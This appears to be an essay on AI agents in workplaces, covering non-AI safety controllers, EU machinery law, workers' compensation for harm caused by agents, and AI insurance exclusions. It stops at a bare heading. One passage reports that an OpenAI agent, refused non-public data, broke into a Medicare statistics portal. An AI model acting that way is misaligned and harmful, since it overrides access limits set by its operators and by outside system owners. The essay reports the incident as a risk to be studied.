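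This is a sensible way to gain from AI without trusting it too much, particularly outdoors, where Beckers expects AI to help systems run safely with fewer disruptions. But people may take less care once they have an assistant. An article on trust in the same issue of DGUV Forum cites a study that found a 12% higher accident risk with ordinary cruise control and a 1.8% higher risk with adaptive cruise control. Drivers with adaptive cruise control had set it well above the speed limit. Similarly, a forklift driver who stops looking over his shoulder because he has a camera could end up less safe than he was without it.

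### A safety system that the agent cannot change

An AI agent can still direct machines if a separate, conventional system keeps people safe. For example, the agent tells a truck to collect a pallet from aisle 7 and may suggest a route and speed. The truck's safety controller, which has no AI in it, reads the scanner, caps the speed and cuts the power if someone is too close. On a robot arm, the safety controller can also limit force and working area.

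The limits follow from physics. A truck travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, needs a stopping distance of

d = vt + v² / 2a

If the truck takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs about 1.9 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, but only 0.4 metres from 0.5 metres per second. The controller therefore allows the higher speed only when the scanner detects enough clear floor, and it never lets the truck exceed 1.5 metres per second, even if the agent orders 3.

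DGUV Test's *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) recommend this arrangement in more general terms. Safety controls must take priority over process control, including AI, and must be protected from tampering by the AI or outsiders. A technical "decision-maker", built to a functional safety standard, keeps the machine in an acceptable state by switching it to reduced operation, moving it to a predefined state or shutting it down. The principles also recommend using conventional technology wherever it can do the job, but state that this advice must change as technology advances.

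The safety proof does not depend on the agent, so the scanner still meets level d after every model update, but only if the agent can't access the scanner's settings. The warehouse should therefore keep the configuration software off any computer the agent can use.

### When limits and a stop are not enough

Stopping is sometimes dangerous. A truck with a tall load may drop it if it brakes hard, and a truck that stops in a fire door blocks the way out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, does not require an emergency stop on machines where one would not lessen the risk, for example because it would prevent the special measures needed to deal with the danger. The builder then has to define another safe response, such as crawling to a parking bay. That is harder to guarantee than cutting the power, because the steering, motor and sensors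 must all keep working.

An agent can also cause harm through a series of moves that are each within the limits. It might send one truck to each end of an aisle, both at walking pace, and leave a picker with no way out except over a rack. Or it might fill a rack with pallets that are each light enough but together too heavy for it. Neither case would trigger the scanner. A conventional program could enforce rules on combinations of moves, such as keeping one end of every occupied aisle clear, but only for combinations that somebody has thought of.

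Many protective scanners on trucks cover only a thin horizontal plane near the floor, so they can miss a load that sticks out at head height. If an agent keeps routing trucks through crowded aisles, the scanners will keep stopping them, which gives staff a reason to disable the scanners. In 2006 the German accident insurers' association estimated that firms had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time. An inspector should therefore treat a high number of stops as a fault in the agent's planning, even if every stop worked.

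### What the Machinery Regulation requires

For most machines, the manufacturer checks its own compliance with the European Union's safety requirements. However, the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body, an independent testing organisation approved for this work, to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and such systems built into a machine. The notified body can examine a sample product, audit the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit. For a built-in system, this requirement covers only the learning system, not the rest of the machine.

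The regulation does not define "self-evolving", as Cristal Standards (2025) point out. The term might cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also the far more common systems whose parameters stay fixed after training. The narrower reading better fits the requirement to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after sale.

The dispute may matter less for protective devices that detect people. These are on a second list, and manufacturers may assess them without a third party only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), no harmonised standards under the regulation dealt with AI as of August 2026. A manufacturer of an AI-based person detector would therefore probably need a notified body to assess the device on either reading.

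The technical requirements resemble the insurers'. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The machine must record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years. These records exist only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so an accident insurer investigating a claim may need another legal basis to get them.

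The Machinery Regulation will still replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. Industry groups had asked for its AI provisions to be postponed, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the date and changed how machinery law fits with the AI Act. Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For up to 18 months, notified bodies will therefore assess self-evolving safety components without those detailed requirements. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

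The warehouse's dispatching agent would mostly fall outside the special procedure, because the agent's purpose is to move goods rather than to protect people. But the European Union also treats a group of machines as one machine if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. A firm that builds such a system for its own use counts as the manufacturer. A warehouse that links trucks, conveyors and an agent might therefore have to assess the risks of their interactions itself, including those between trucks at opposite ends of an aisle.

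### Standards and certification

Standards for AI in safety functions are less mature than the law that will rely on them. ISO 12100 sets out how to assess a machine's risks, and ISO/TR 22100-5, listed at six pages in DIN Media's catalogue (*Safety of machinery*, 2021), adds guidance on machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, covers AI and functional safety more fully. It distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that the designer has isolated so that it can't affect one. A separate safety controller is meant to achieve this isolation. These last two documents are technical reports, so they give advice but set no requirements. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development in early 2026.

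The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, including limits on how hard a robot may press against or strike different parts of the body. Those limits apply whether a programmer or an AI agent chose the robot's movements.

Occupational safety bodies are trying to influence future standards. KAN, a German commission in which employers, workers, government and accident insurers agree on joint positions on standards, has issued a paper on what standards committees should include when their work involves both AI and safety at work (KAN, 2025).

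DGUV Test is the accident insurers' network of testing and certification bodies. Manufacturers can ask it to test a product and can use the DGUV Test mark if the product passes. Several of its bodies have also acted as notified bodies under the old directive. Its principles on AI have no legal force, but they are meant to guide test requirements for particular products. Like the Hartford boiler company, the insurers behind DGUV Test lose money if a dangerous product passes its tests. But DGUV Test competes for customers with private testing companies, which could make it reluctant to be much stricter than they are.

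A truck's safety certificate does not cover everything an agent might do with a fleet. The certifier can confirm that the truck stops for a person, but the warehouse still has to decide how many trucks may share an aisle with workers picking orders.

### Agents that touch no machine

The separate limit also suits agents that only direct people. The cap of 110 items an hour that the inspector tested works like the speed cap in a truck. The firm should log each request that the cap blocks. If the cap blocked forty requests last month, somebody should find out why the agent requested more than 110 so often.

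An emergency stop can also work for an AI agent that sets rotas and pick rates, provided the firm has a fallback. An inspector's order to stop the agent should require one. The firm could return to the last rota a supervisor approved, with a fixed pick rate. It should practise the switch during a normal shift, just as it would test a truck's emergency stop.

Failure rates per hour are much less useful here. A truck that hits someone has clearly failed, but an agent that raises the pace by 0.5% a week may be doing what the firm asked, and the failure can't be traced to any single hour. The harm builds up over months and varies from person to person, so no sensor can detect when the work becomes too much. A firm could still measure how often the cap fails, since it is ordinary software, but this would only show whether the agent stays below 110, not whether 110 is safe for the pickers.

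## Which harms done by AI agents count as work injuries

An accident insurer saves money by preventing a harm only if it would otherwise pay for it. It clearly gains from a speed limit that stops trucks from crushing people's feet, but whether it gains from a limit on monitoring depends on how the law defines a work injury. The definitions in Germany, California and New South Wales agree fairly well on sudden physical injuries and differ most on mental illness.

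### Accidents and diseases

According to the legal publisher Haufe, German law defines an accident as an event that lasts no longer than one shift, acts on the body from outside, and damages health or causes death. The person must be insured and doing insured work at the time, and that work must have led to the event. The "from outside" requirement is easy to meet, since the Federal Social Court has accepted a train driver's own braking as an outside event.

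Harm that builds up over several shifts can count only as an occupational disease, according to betanet, a German guide to social law. Normally the disease must be on a government list. Since April 2025 the list has included damage to the shoulder's rotator cuff from years of intensive strain, which might help some pickers. According to betanet, insurers can accept an unlisted disease in exceptional cases, if new medical findings show that a particular occupation puts people at higher risk of it than the rest of the population. This exception is not a general hardship clause, according to a court decision summarised by DGUV, so a worker can prove that her job made her ill and still receive no compensation.

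In California, which has no list of qualifying injuries, insurers pay for any injury that arises out of and in the course of employment, including one that builds up through repeated physical or mental strain. For a physical injury, work only has to be one contributing cause.

New South Wales has a stricter test for diseases than California. *Psychological injury of workers and compensation under the statutory scheme* (McMahon, 2017) sets out the state's basic definition, which covers injuries arising out of or in the course of employment. Employment must be the main contributing factor to a disease, but only a substantial contributing factor to most other injuries.

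None of these tests depends on whether a person or an AI agent gave the order that led to a physical injury, so a picker with a crushed foot can claim compensation without explaining how the dispatching software works.

### Mental illness without a physical injury

German accident insurance can cover a sudden psychological shock. Insults, threats and very distressing conversations can count as accidents, according to betanet, so a single abusive message from an AI agent might qualify if it made someone ill. Months of pressure from an agent can't count as an accident, because an accident has to happen within one shift.

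That leaves the rules on occupational diseases, and the official list contains no mental illness. In 2023 the Federal Social Court ruled on the case of a paramedic who attributed his post-traumatic stress disorder to call-outs that included suicides and a killing spree. BPtK (2023), the chamber of psychotherapists, welcomed the ruling as the first recognition of a mental illness as an occupational disease, but DGUV reports that the court accepted such a claim in principle and sent the case back to a lower court to establish the facts. *Posttraumatische Belastungsstörung eines Rettungssanitäters als „Wie-Berufskrankheit“* (Forchert, 2024), published in the insurers' own journal, objected that the judges had in effect created a new occupational disease.

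The ruling probably won't help warehouse staff, because the evidence has to cover a whole occupation. The Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg, a regional social court, heard the case of a man who had exhumed and reburied bodies, and its judgment records an assessment that research could not show a higher rate of such trauma in his occupation. A higher rate would probably be even harder to show for people who pick parcels.

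Depression raises a further problem. In a report for German trade unions, Hien (2025) describes how researchers struggle to separate the effects of work from family and personal vulnerability, and how differently their studies measure the illness. The size of the risk matters as well. If a working condition multiplies the risk of a disease by R, the share of cases among exposed workers that would not otherwise have occurred is

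(R − 1) / R

The more cautious estimate for job strain was a 27% higher risk of depression, so R is 1.27 and the share is 21%. Even if strain caused all of that difference, about four in five depressed workers under strain would have become depressed anyway. The risk has to double before work is the more likely explanation in an individual case, and German medical experts often look for a doubling before they recommend a disease for the list. But the formula understates the role of work, because it leaves out people whose depression came earlier or got worse because of strain.

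Workers' compensation in California covers a purely psychiatric injury if the worker has a diagnosed disorder and events at work account for more than half of all its causes combined. The worker must usually have been with the employer for at least six months. The insurer owes nothing if lawful personnel actions taken in good faith, such as fair discipline, were a substantial cause, which the law defines as at least 35% to 40% of the total causation. Other states are stricter. Florida, for example, doesn't cover a mental injury that comes only from stress, fright or excitement, with exceptions for emergency workers.

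In New South Wales a worker must now identify a "relevant event" that caused their illness. NSW Parliament's *Workers Compensation Legislation Amendment Act 2025* (2025) lists events including violence, traumatic incidents, harassment, bullying and excessive work demands. The event must have a real and direct connection to the job, and employment must be the main contributing factor to the illness. Ordinary work stress generally doesn't qualify, according to *Workers Compensation Reform FAQs* (2026) from SIRA, the state's insurance regulator.

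Two of these definitions fit AI agents badly. Bullying means that "an individual or a group of individuals" repeatedly behaves unreasonably towards a worker. An agent that sends a picker forty warnings a week is probably not an individual, although the manager who configured it is. Work demands are excessive only if they are persistent, unreasonable and beyond what the worker's role requires. If an agent raises the pace by 0.5% a week, the firm can argue after a year that the role now requires 130 items an hour. The decision-maker must also consider the industry's usual patterns of work, which will shift if most warehouses buy the same agent.

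Employers also have a defence, because the insurer doesn't pay if reasonable management action was "the significant cause" of the illness. NSW Parliament substituted that phrase for "predominantly caused by" in an amendment. Such action includes decisions about how work is assigned and to whom, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Psychological injury claims overhaul the centrepiece of NSW workers' compensation reforms*. A firm could therefore defend its agent's rota as reasonable management, but it would also have to show that it acted reasonably, which is difficult if nobody looked at the rota before it went out.

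### New safety duties and narrower compensation in New South Wales

New South Wales narrowed compensation claims for psychological injury while it was adding a duty on digital work systems. The government had first put that duty in the same bill as some of those compensation cuts. The narrower compensation rules took effect on 1 July 2026, before employers' new digital duties started.

The 2025 compensation law passed only after the government dropped higher impairment thresholds for long-term benefits, according to Mallesons' *AI related changes coming to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. A 2026 law then raised the thresholds. Weekly payments for a psychological injury now stop after 130 weeks unless the worker has at least 25% permanent impairment, rising to 28% in July 2029. SIRA notes that workers who have at least 21% impairment but miss the higher threshold can get one more year of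 payments.

Few workers with psychological injuries will be assessed as having at least 25% impairment. Healthed's *NSW psychological injury reforms*, a guide for family doctors, reports that assessors found at least 15% impairment in 1,514 such workers in 2024–25, but at least 25% in only 88 of them.

The government's case rests mainly on cost. Cueto reports that the average psychological claim rose from A$146,000 in 2019–20 to A$288,542 in 2024–25. The government made some concessions to its critics. It added excessive work demands to the list of compensable causes after consulting on a draft, according to the NSW Government's *Protecting workers compensation for future generations*. It also spent money on prevention. SafeWork NSW gained 51 inspectors in March 2026, 20 of them dedicated to psychosocial risks, and employers must now follow the state's code of practice on those risks or take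 measures that are at least as protective.

The two sets of rules still don't match. The digital duty will require firms to consider whether monitoring is excessive, while the compensation law mentions unreasonable surveillance only as one factor in judging work demands. EML (2026), a claims manager, tells employers that the same conduct may meet the definition in one law but not in another. An inspector could therefore act against a firm's monitoring even when its insurer has no compensation to pay.

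### Six cases

**A crash caused by fatigue.** An agent gives a delivery driver a shift that ends at 10 p.m. and another that starts at 5 a.m. the next day, and during the second she falls asleep at the wheel and crashes. Insurers in all three places would normally pay, and she doesn't have to prove that the rota was unreasonable. A German insurer could argue that falling asleep has an internal cause, like the epileptic seizure that betanet gives as an example of an uninsured event. But the rota is good evidence that work made her tired.

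If she crashes on the way home instead, she would be covered in Germany but usually not in California. New South Wales would cover her only if the job had a real and substantial connection with the accident, which having seven hours between shifts might establish. German law also excludes commuting accidents from the surcharges for firms with bad records, so the insurer would pay for the crash without surcharging the firm that deployed the agent for it.

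**Depression after months of monitoring.** An agent times a picker's pauses for eight months and warns her about each long one, and she becomes depressed. In Germany she would almost certainly get nothing from accident insurance, though her health insurance would pay for treatment. In California she could win if a psychiatrist attributed more than half of the illness to work, but the insurer would probably reply that the warnings were good-faith personnel actions. In New South Wales she would have to present the monitoring as part of excessive work demands, describe what happened, name the people involved and give dates, which the agent's log could supply.

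A worker who loses her compensation claim can't necessarily sue her employer instead. California's courts have applied the exclusive remedy rule to emotional distress from ordinary workplace conduct even where compensation pays nothing for it. In New South Wales, a worker with an accepted psychological claim can sue for damages only if the employer was negligent and her impairment reaches 25%.

**A worker hurt by a client's agent.** An outside technician is repairing a conveyor in the warehouse when a truck dispatched by the warehouse's agent hits her. Her employer's insurer pays in all three places. Her employer's claims record gets worse even though it had no control over the agent, as a staffing firm's does when one of its temporary pickers is hurt. The insurer may be able to recover the money from the warehouse through subrogation, the right to reclaim what it has paid from a third party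 that caused the loss. It generally must prove fault, and German law restricts some of these claims where employees of both firms were working together on the site.

AI agents can already hire self-employed people through RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 for booking people to run errands such as collecting parcels. Someone who falls downstairs while collecting a parcel for an unknown customer's agent is in a much weaker position to claim compensation than an employee. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in 2026 and let an agent recruit the staff. Andon Labs itself employed them, so ordinary compensation rules apply.

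An agent can't be an employer because it is not a legal person, so her claim depends on her relationship with whoever runs it. German accident insurance also covers people who work "like employees" for someone else's business. Brief help is enough, and lecture slides by the labour lawyer Seiwerth give the example of pushing a car. But the work must resemble employment and must not mainly serve the helper's own interests, which probably excludes a person who runs errands as her own business. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hirer proves her independence, with many exceptions, and New South Wales treats some contractors as workers. Before claiming, she would have to find out who the hirer is, and the hirer may have no compensation insurance.

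**Stress or lost skill that appears after years.** After six years of handling only the cases that the agent can't resolve, the firm's transport planner is exhausted and can no longer build a delivery plan herself. A claim for exhaustion faces the same obstacles as the picker's claim for depression, with older evidence and more competing causes. Lost skill is neither an injury nor a disease, so no insurer in the three places pays for it, even if it keeps her from getting her next job.

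The loss can also affect other people. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was observational and the doctors had also become busier, so AI may not explain the whole drop, but any part it does explain harms patients.

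Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files.

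OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or personal information. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September. The agency's staff noticed the email a day later, and some of its security analysts then worked on the problem overnight. If one of them had fallen ill from overwork, her claim would have gone to the Australian government's compensation scheme and not to OpenAI's compensation insurer, so that insurer had no financial reason to prevent the breach.

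The table shows the likely result of each case.

| Case | Germany | California | New South Wales | Who bears most of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fatigue crash while working | Covered | Covered | Covered | Insurer |
| Fatigue crash on the way home | Covered | Usually not covered | Covered if the job had a real and substantial connection | Insurer in Germany, often the worker elsewhere |
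| Depression after monitoring | Almost certainly not covered | Covered if work is more than half the cause | Covered only as excessive work demands | Mostly the worker |
| Employee hurt by a client's agent | Covered | Covered | Covered | Her own employer's insurer |
| Self-employed person hired by an agent | Covered only if the work resembles employment | Covered if the hirer can't prove independence | Some contractors covered | Mostly the worker |
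| Stress that shows after years | Almost certainly not covered | Possible but hard to prove | Covered only as excessive work demands | Mostly the worker |
| Lost skill | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | The worker, sometimes customers or patients |
| Breach of an outside system | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Outsiders |

Accident insurers pay for sudden physical injuries to employees, regardless of whose agent was involved, and for some gradual physical injuries. Workers themselves bear the losses from most gradual mental harm, from lost skills, and from many injuries suffered while self-employed. Insurers have the least incentive to prevent harm from the pace and monitoring of work, the aspects of jobs that agents are likely to change most.

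### Asbestos and silica

Insurers have already faced work-related diseases that usually take years or decades to appear. Breathing asbestos fibres scars the lungs and can cause cancer, and breathing silica dust from stone and sand causes a similar scarring called silicosis.

In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the American life insurer Prudential, wrote that life insurers in the United States and Canada generally refused to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was unhealthy. Life insurers pay for a death whatever caused it, so they had reason to notice the danger. Refusing coverage saved them the cost of these deaths but did not reduce the dust in the factories.

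The evidence soon became much stronger. In 1930 a British government study by Edward Merewether and Charles Price found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers. From 1929 Anthony Lanza, a doctor at Metropolitan Life, examined workers for American asbestos companies and found the disease in roughly half of them. His study did not appear until 1935, and letters that emerged in later lawsuits show that lawyers for Johns-Manville, a large asbestos manufacturer, had asked for changes that made the disease look milder.

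Compensation insurers at first had little money at stake in occupational disease, because most American compensation laws covered accidents and few diseases. That changed in the early 1930s because of silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing silica dust. Several hundred men died after digging the Hawks Nest tunnel in West Virginia through rock rich in silica, and workers with silicosis in other industries sued their employers in large numbers. Some insurers sent engineers to measure dust and recommend ventilation. Others raised premiums steeply or cancelled policies, and employers X-rayed their workers and dismissed those with damaged lungs.

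Employers and insurers then supported adding silicosis to workers' compensation, on restrictive terms. New York's 1936 law capped silicosis benefits at $3,000 and paid nothing for partial disability. The lawsuits stopped, and much of the cost moved to the sick workers and their families.

A simple calculation shows why even an insurer that expects to pay has little reason to act. Suppose a case of lung disease will cost $100,000 in 30 years. At 5% interest, avoiding it is worth

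100,000 / 1.05³⁰ ≈ $23,000

today. If the insurer sees only a 20% chance that it will be the one to pay, it should spend no more than about $4,600 on prevention.

American asbestos victims recovered large sums from manufacturers, which the exclusive remedy rule did not protect, but the money came decades too late to get the factories cleaned up. By 2002 about 730,000 people had made claims, and companies and their liability insurers had spent around $70 billion, according to the research organisation RAND.

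The German record is better in some respects. The government listed severe silicosis as an occupational disease in 1929, asbestosis in 1936 and lung cancer combined with asbestosis in 1943, well before most other countries, and the statutory insurers had to pay. The miners' insurer ran a silicosis research institute in Bochum. From 1972 the insurers kept a central register of people who had worked with asbestos, so that doctors could examine them long after they left the job.

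Yet West Germany still used well over 100,000 tonnes of asbestos a year in the 1970s, and Germany did not ban it until 1993. Making insurers pay for the disease was clearly not enough to end asbestos use. The insurers paid decades after the exposure and divided the cost among whichever firms were members by then.

A more encouraging example comes from Queensland, where the public compensation insurer began paying in 2018 for health checks for people who cut kitchen benchtops from engineered stone, which is very rich in silica. Doctors found silicosis in about a fifth of those checked. Australia banned the material from July 2024. New South Wales later created a register of workers exposed to silica, and businesses that do high-risk silica work have had to supply information for it since October 2025, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

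A similar register for AI agents would cost little, because the software already records how fast each person worked and how closely it monitored them. But no medical test can show that a job caused someone's depression, whereas a lung scan can reveal silicosis. A register would therefore help individual claims less than research on whole occupations, the kind of evidence German law requires before insurers can accept an unlisted disease.

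### Whether protecting workers also protects outsiders

Compensation insurers mostly don't pay when an agent harms customers, passers-by, suppliers or the owners of data. Li assigns such losses to cyber, professional and general liability insurance. Inspectorates can go somewhat further, because British and New South Wales safety law also protects non-workers whose health a business puts at risk. An inspector can stop a truck that endangers a visiting customer, but has no power over stolen data or a supplier's lost money unless someone's safety is at stake.

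Defenders of accident insurers can reply that measures against work injuries often protect everyone nearby. A warehouse truck that brakes for pickers also protects visitors, and a rota that keeps delivery drivers from falling asleep at the wheel protects other people on the road. This is a good argument for physical hazards. Insurers who paid for property damage from boilers also saved lives by inspecting them.

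But the insurer will still buy too little protection. Suppose a sensor costs $10,000 and would prevent $4,000 of injuries to workers and $30,000 of injuries to visitors. The sensor is worth installing, but a compensation insurer would lose $6,000 by paying for it. If the sensor prevented $12,000 of injuries to workers instead, the insurer would gain by buying it, and visitors would be protected for free.

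The interests of workers and outsiders sometimes conflict. If a firm replaces its delivery drivers with driverless vans, its workers' compensation insurer no longer has to cover injuries to drivers. Pedestrians may be safer or less safe than before, but the insurer has no financial reason to find out which.

For the Medicare breach, the benefit to workers was close to zero. A cap on pick rates or a scanner on a truck would not have kept the agent out of the portal, though strict limits on its access to outside systems might have. A warehouse could set such limits for its own agent in the same permission settings that cap the pick rate. Its compensation insurer would have reason to check the cap, but not the agent's access to government websites.

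## Insurance that reaches the vendors and developers of AI agents

Workers' compensation makes the employer pay for injuries, but an employer controls only part of what its AI agent does. A warehouse operator chooses the agent's instructions and permissions. The vendor designs the agent, and a third company, the developer, often supplies the model inside it. Neither the vendor nor the developer pays the warehouse's compensation premium, so neither loses money when a faster pick rate injures two pickers.

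### Recovering the money from the vendor

A compensation insurer can try to recover its money through subrogation. After paying $80,000 for a picker's back injury, it can use her right to claim against anyone else who caused the injury. In Germany, her claim passes to the insurer by law. In the United States, she can usually sue the vendor herself, and the insurer takes its repayment from what she wins.

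Someone then has to prove that the vendor was negligent or that the agent was defective, and that this caused the injury. That is realistic if a software fault caused a truck to hit her. If she strained her back, the vendor can argue that the warehouse did not cap the pick rate and that she might have hurt herself anyway. Experts who can replay the agent's decisions could easily cost more than $80,000. Insurers will therefore probably pursue claims over deaths and severely disabling injuries, and accept the losses from more common injuries.

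German insurers already use a cheaper method for other kinds of accident. Under a sharing agreement (*Teilungsabkommen*), a liability insurer pays a fixed percentage of a social insurer's costs for a class of cases, usually up to a ceiling, and the two don't argue about fault. No such agreement for AI agents appears to exist as of late 2026.

The European Union has made it easier to bring claims against software companies. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects that their own updates introduce. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. An insurer that has taken over an injured person's rights can use these rules too. But the rules cover only products sold after 9 December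 2026, so they would not help with the warehouse's injuries in March.

Some lawyers doubt that the directive will change much. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks it keeps the limits that made the 1985 version largely ineffective. Few people won claims under the old directive. An agent that raises the pace of work because the warehouse asked for more output may not be defective. Claims are harder still in Britain, where the law mostly treats AI as a service or digital content, so claimants have to prove negligence. American courts disagree about whether software is a product.

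### Contracts and purchasing rules

Vendors use contracts to limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the warehouse pays $30,000 a year for its agent under such terms, it can recover at most $30,000, even though the two back injuries add about $100,000 to its premiums.

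The cap does not bind the picker, who never signed the contract, so a claim based on her rights can usually exceed it. But a vendor can still protect itself by having the warehouse promise to reimburse it for injury claims, or promise that the warehouse's insurer will give up subrogation. In most American states, an employer that promises reimbursement in writing has to pay, even though exclusive remedy would otherwise have protected it. A compensation insurer therefore has good reason to read its customers' contracts with AI vendors.

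A single warehouse has little chance of negotiating better terms. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from the few leading model developers that they would refuse from other suppliers. An insurer that covers a thousand warehouses could bargain better by giving a premium credit only to firms whose vendors agree to announce model updates in advance, hand over logs after an injury, and not pass injury claims back to the customer.

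German insurers could build on DGUV Regulation 1, which already requires employers who order work equipment to instruct the supplier in writing to meet the relevant safety requirements. The BGHW could explain what that instruction should contain when a warehouse buys an agent.

A possible drawback of purchasing rules is that most of the insurer's customers will end up with the same two agents if only two vendors accept its terms.

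### One fault in thousands of workplaces

Insurance works because accidents in different firms are mostly independent, so good and bad luck average out. For example, if an insurer covers 5,000 warehouses, and each has a 2% chance a year of a fatal truck accident costing $500,000, the insurer expects 100 accidents and $50 million of claims a year, or $10,000 per warehouse. If the accidents are independent, there will be more than 120 in only about one year in 50.

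The 5,000 warehouses might instead all run the same agent, with every accident caused by a faulty model update that has a 2% chance of arriving in any year. The insurer's average cost is the same, but its risk is very different because all the claims fall in the years when a faulty update arrives.

| | Independent accidents | One shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average claims per year | $50 million | $50 million |
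| Ordinary year | About $50 million | Nothing |
| One year in 50 | About $60 million or more | $2.5 billion |

A modest reserve is enough if accidents are independent. With the shared fault, though, the insurer would have to save every premium for 50 years to pay for one bad update, which might come in the first year. Adding customers doesn't help if they use the same agent.

Real warehouses fall between these extremes. If σ is the standard deviation of one firm's yearly cost and ρ is the correlation between any two firms, the standard deviation of the average cost across n firms is

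σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Here σ is $70,000. With no correlation, the average cost per warehouse varies by about $990 from year to year. A correlation of 1% raises that to about $7,070, because the ρ under the square root does not shrink as n grows.

Warehouses have different layouts, and a scanner that the agent can't change will still stop most trucks. Even so, if a bad update killed someone in one warehouse out of ten before the vendor withdrew it, the insurer would owe $250 million, five times its usual yearly claims. The vendor could greatly reduce this danger by sending each update to a few customers first.

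Compensation insurers can't exclude AI from their coverage, because the law fixes what an injured worker receives. Reinsurers, which cover insurers' own largest losses, can exclude it, and that could leave a compensation insurer to bear all the losses from a fault that affects thousands of workplaces.

Recovering $250 million from the vendor or developer might also be impossible, since a small vendor would probably go bankrupt. According to CSIS, OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks by October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

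### Exclusions in ordinary policies

Liability insurers don't have the compensation insurers' obligation, and many are preparing to stop covering AI risks. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered three exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and defamation. Another applies to product liability cover, which an agent's vendor would buy.

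More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April, according to CSIS. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. However, a filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, and AIG, which filed for one, said it had no plans to use it.

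The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a picker's lawyer mentions the scheduling agent in a complaint, a vendor with that clause might have to pay for its own defence. That seems far too broad, even from an insurer's point of view, because most businesses now use software with some AI in it. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

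These exclusions matter to accident insurers mostly because of subrogation. An insurer can win its case against a vendor and still collect nothing if the vendor has neither money nor insurance.

Cyber insurers have been revising their wording, both to add AI cover and to restrict it. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters now ask customers how they govern AI. AXA XL has offered an AI extension since 2024, but only to firms that develop or deploy their own generative models, which excludes a warehouse that rents a model. In July the ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

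Many cyber policies refer to the acts of a "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for damage that an AI agent caused on its own. Most cyber policies also exclude bodily injury, so even a broader definition would rarely help an injured worker.

CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of American AI deployment, and says it currently regulates by withdrawing coverage. This is more a forecast than a finding, because the paper does not identify firms that gave up AI for lack of insurance, and AI use kept growing while the exclusions spread. The paper recommends licensed bodies to verify AI systems, and its sponsor, Fathom, is a non-profit that promotes such bodies.

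Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the worries to prove exaggerated. They argue that many existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and that explicit cover will follow the growth of cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about the size of the market, but a large market would not necessarily make anyone safer.

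### Specialist cover

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re has offered one called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on an error rate for a particular system, and Munich Re pays if the system exceeds that rate. Armilla, which sells cover backed by syndicates at Lloyd's of London, insures against underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer. Testudo, which entered the market in January 2026, insures companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. AIUC, the start-up where Trout works, covers agents for up to $50 million.

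These policies mainly protect firms from financial losses and lawsuits. An error rate is a good measure for a system that reads invoices, because someone can check each one, but a poor measure for an agent that sets pick rates in a warehouse, because the agent can hit every output target while wearing out the staff. Workers' compensation insurers have one advantage over specialist AI insurers, who face losses from a few hundred dollars to more than a billion. Compensation insurers know roughly what a back injury costs, whatever caused it, so they need to learn only how often agents contribute to one.

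### What AIUC-1 requires

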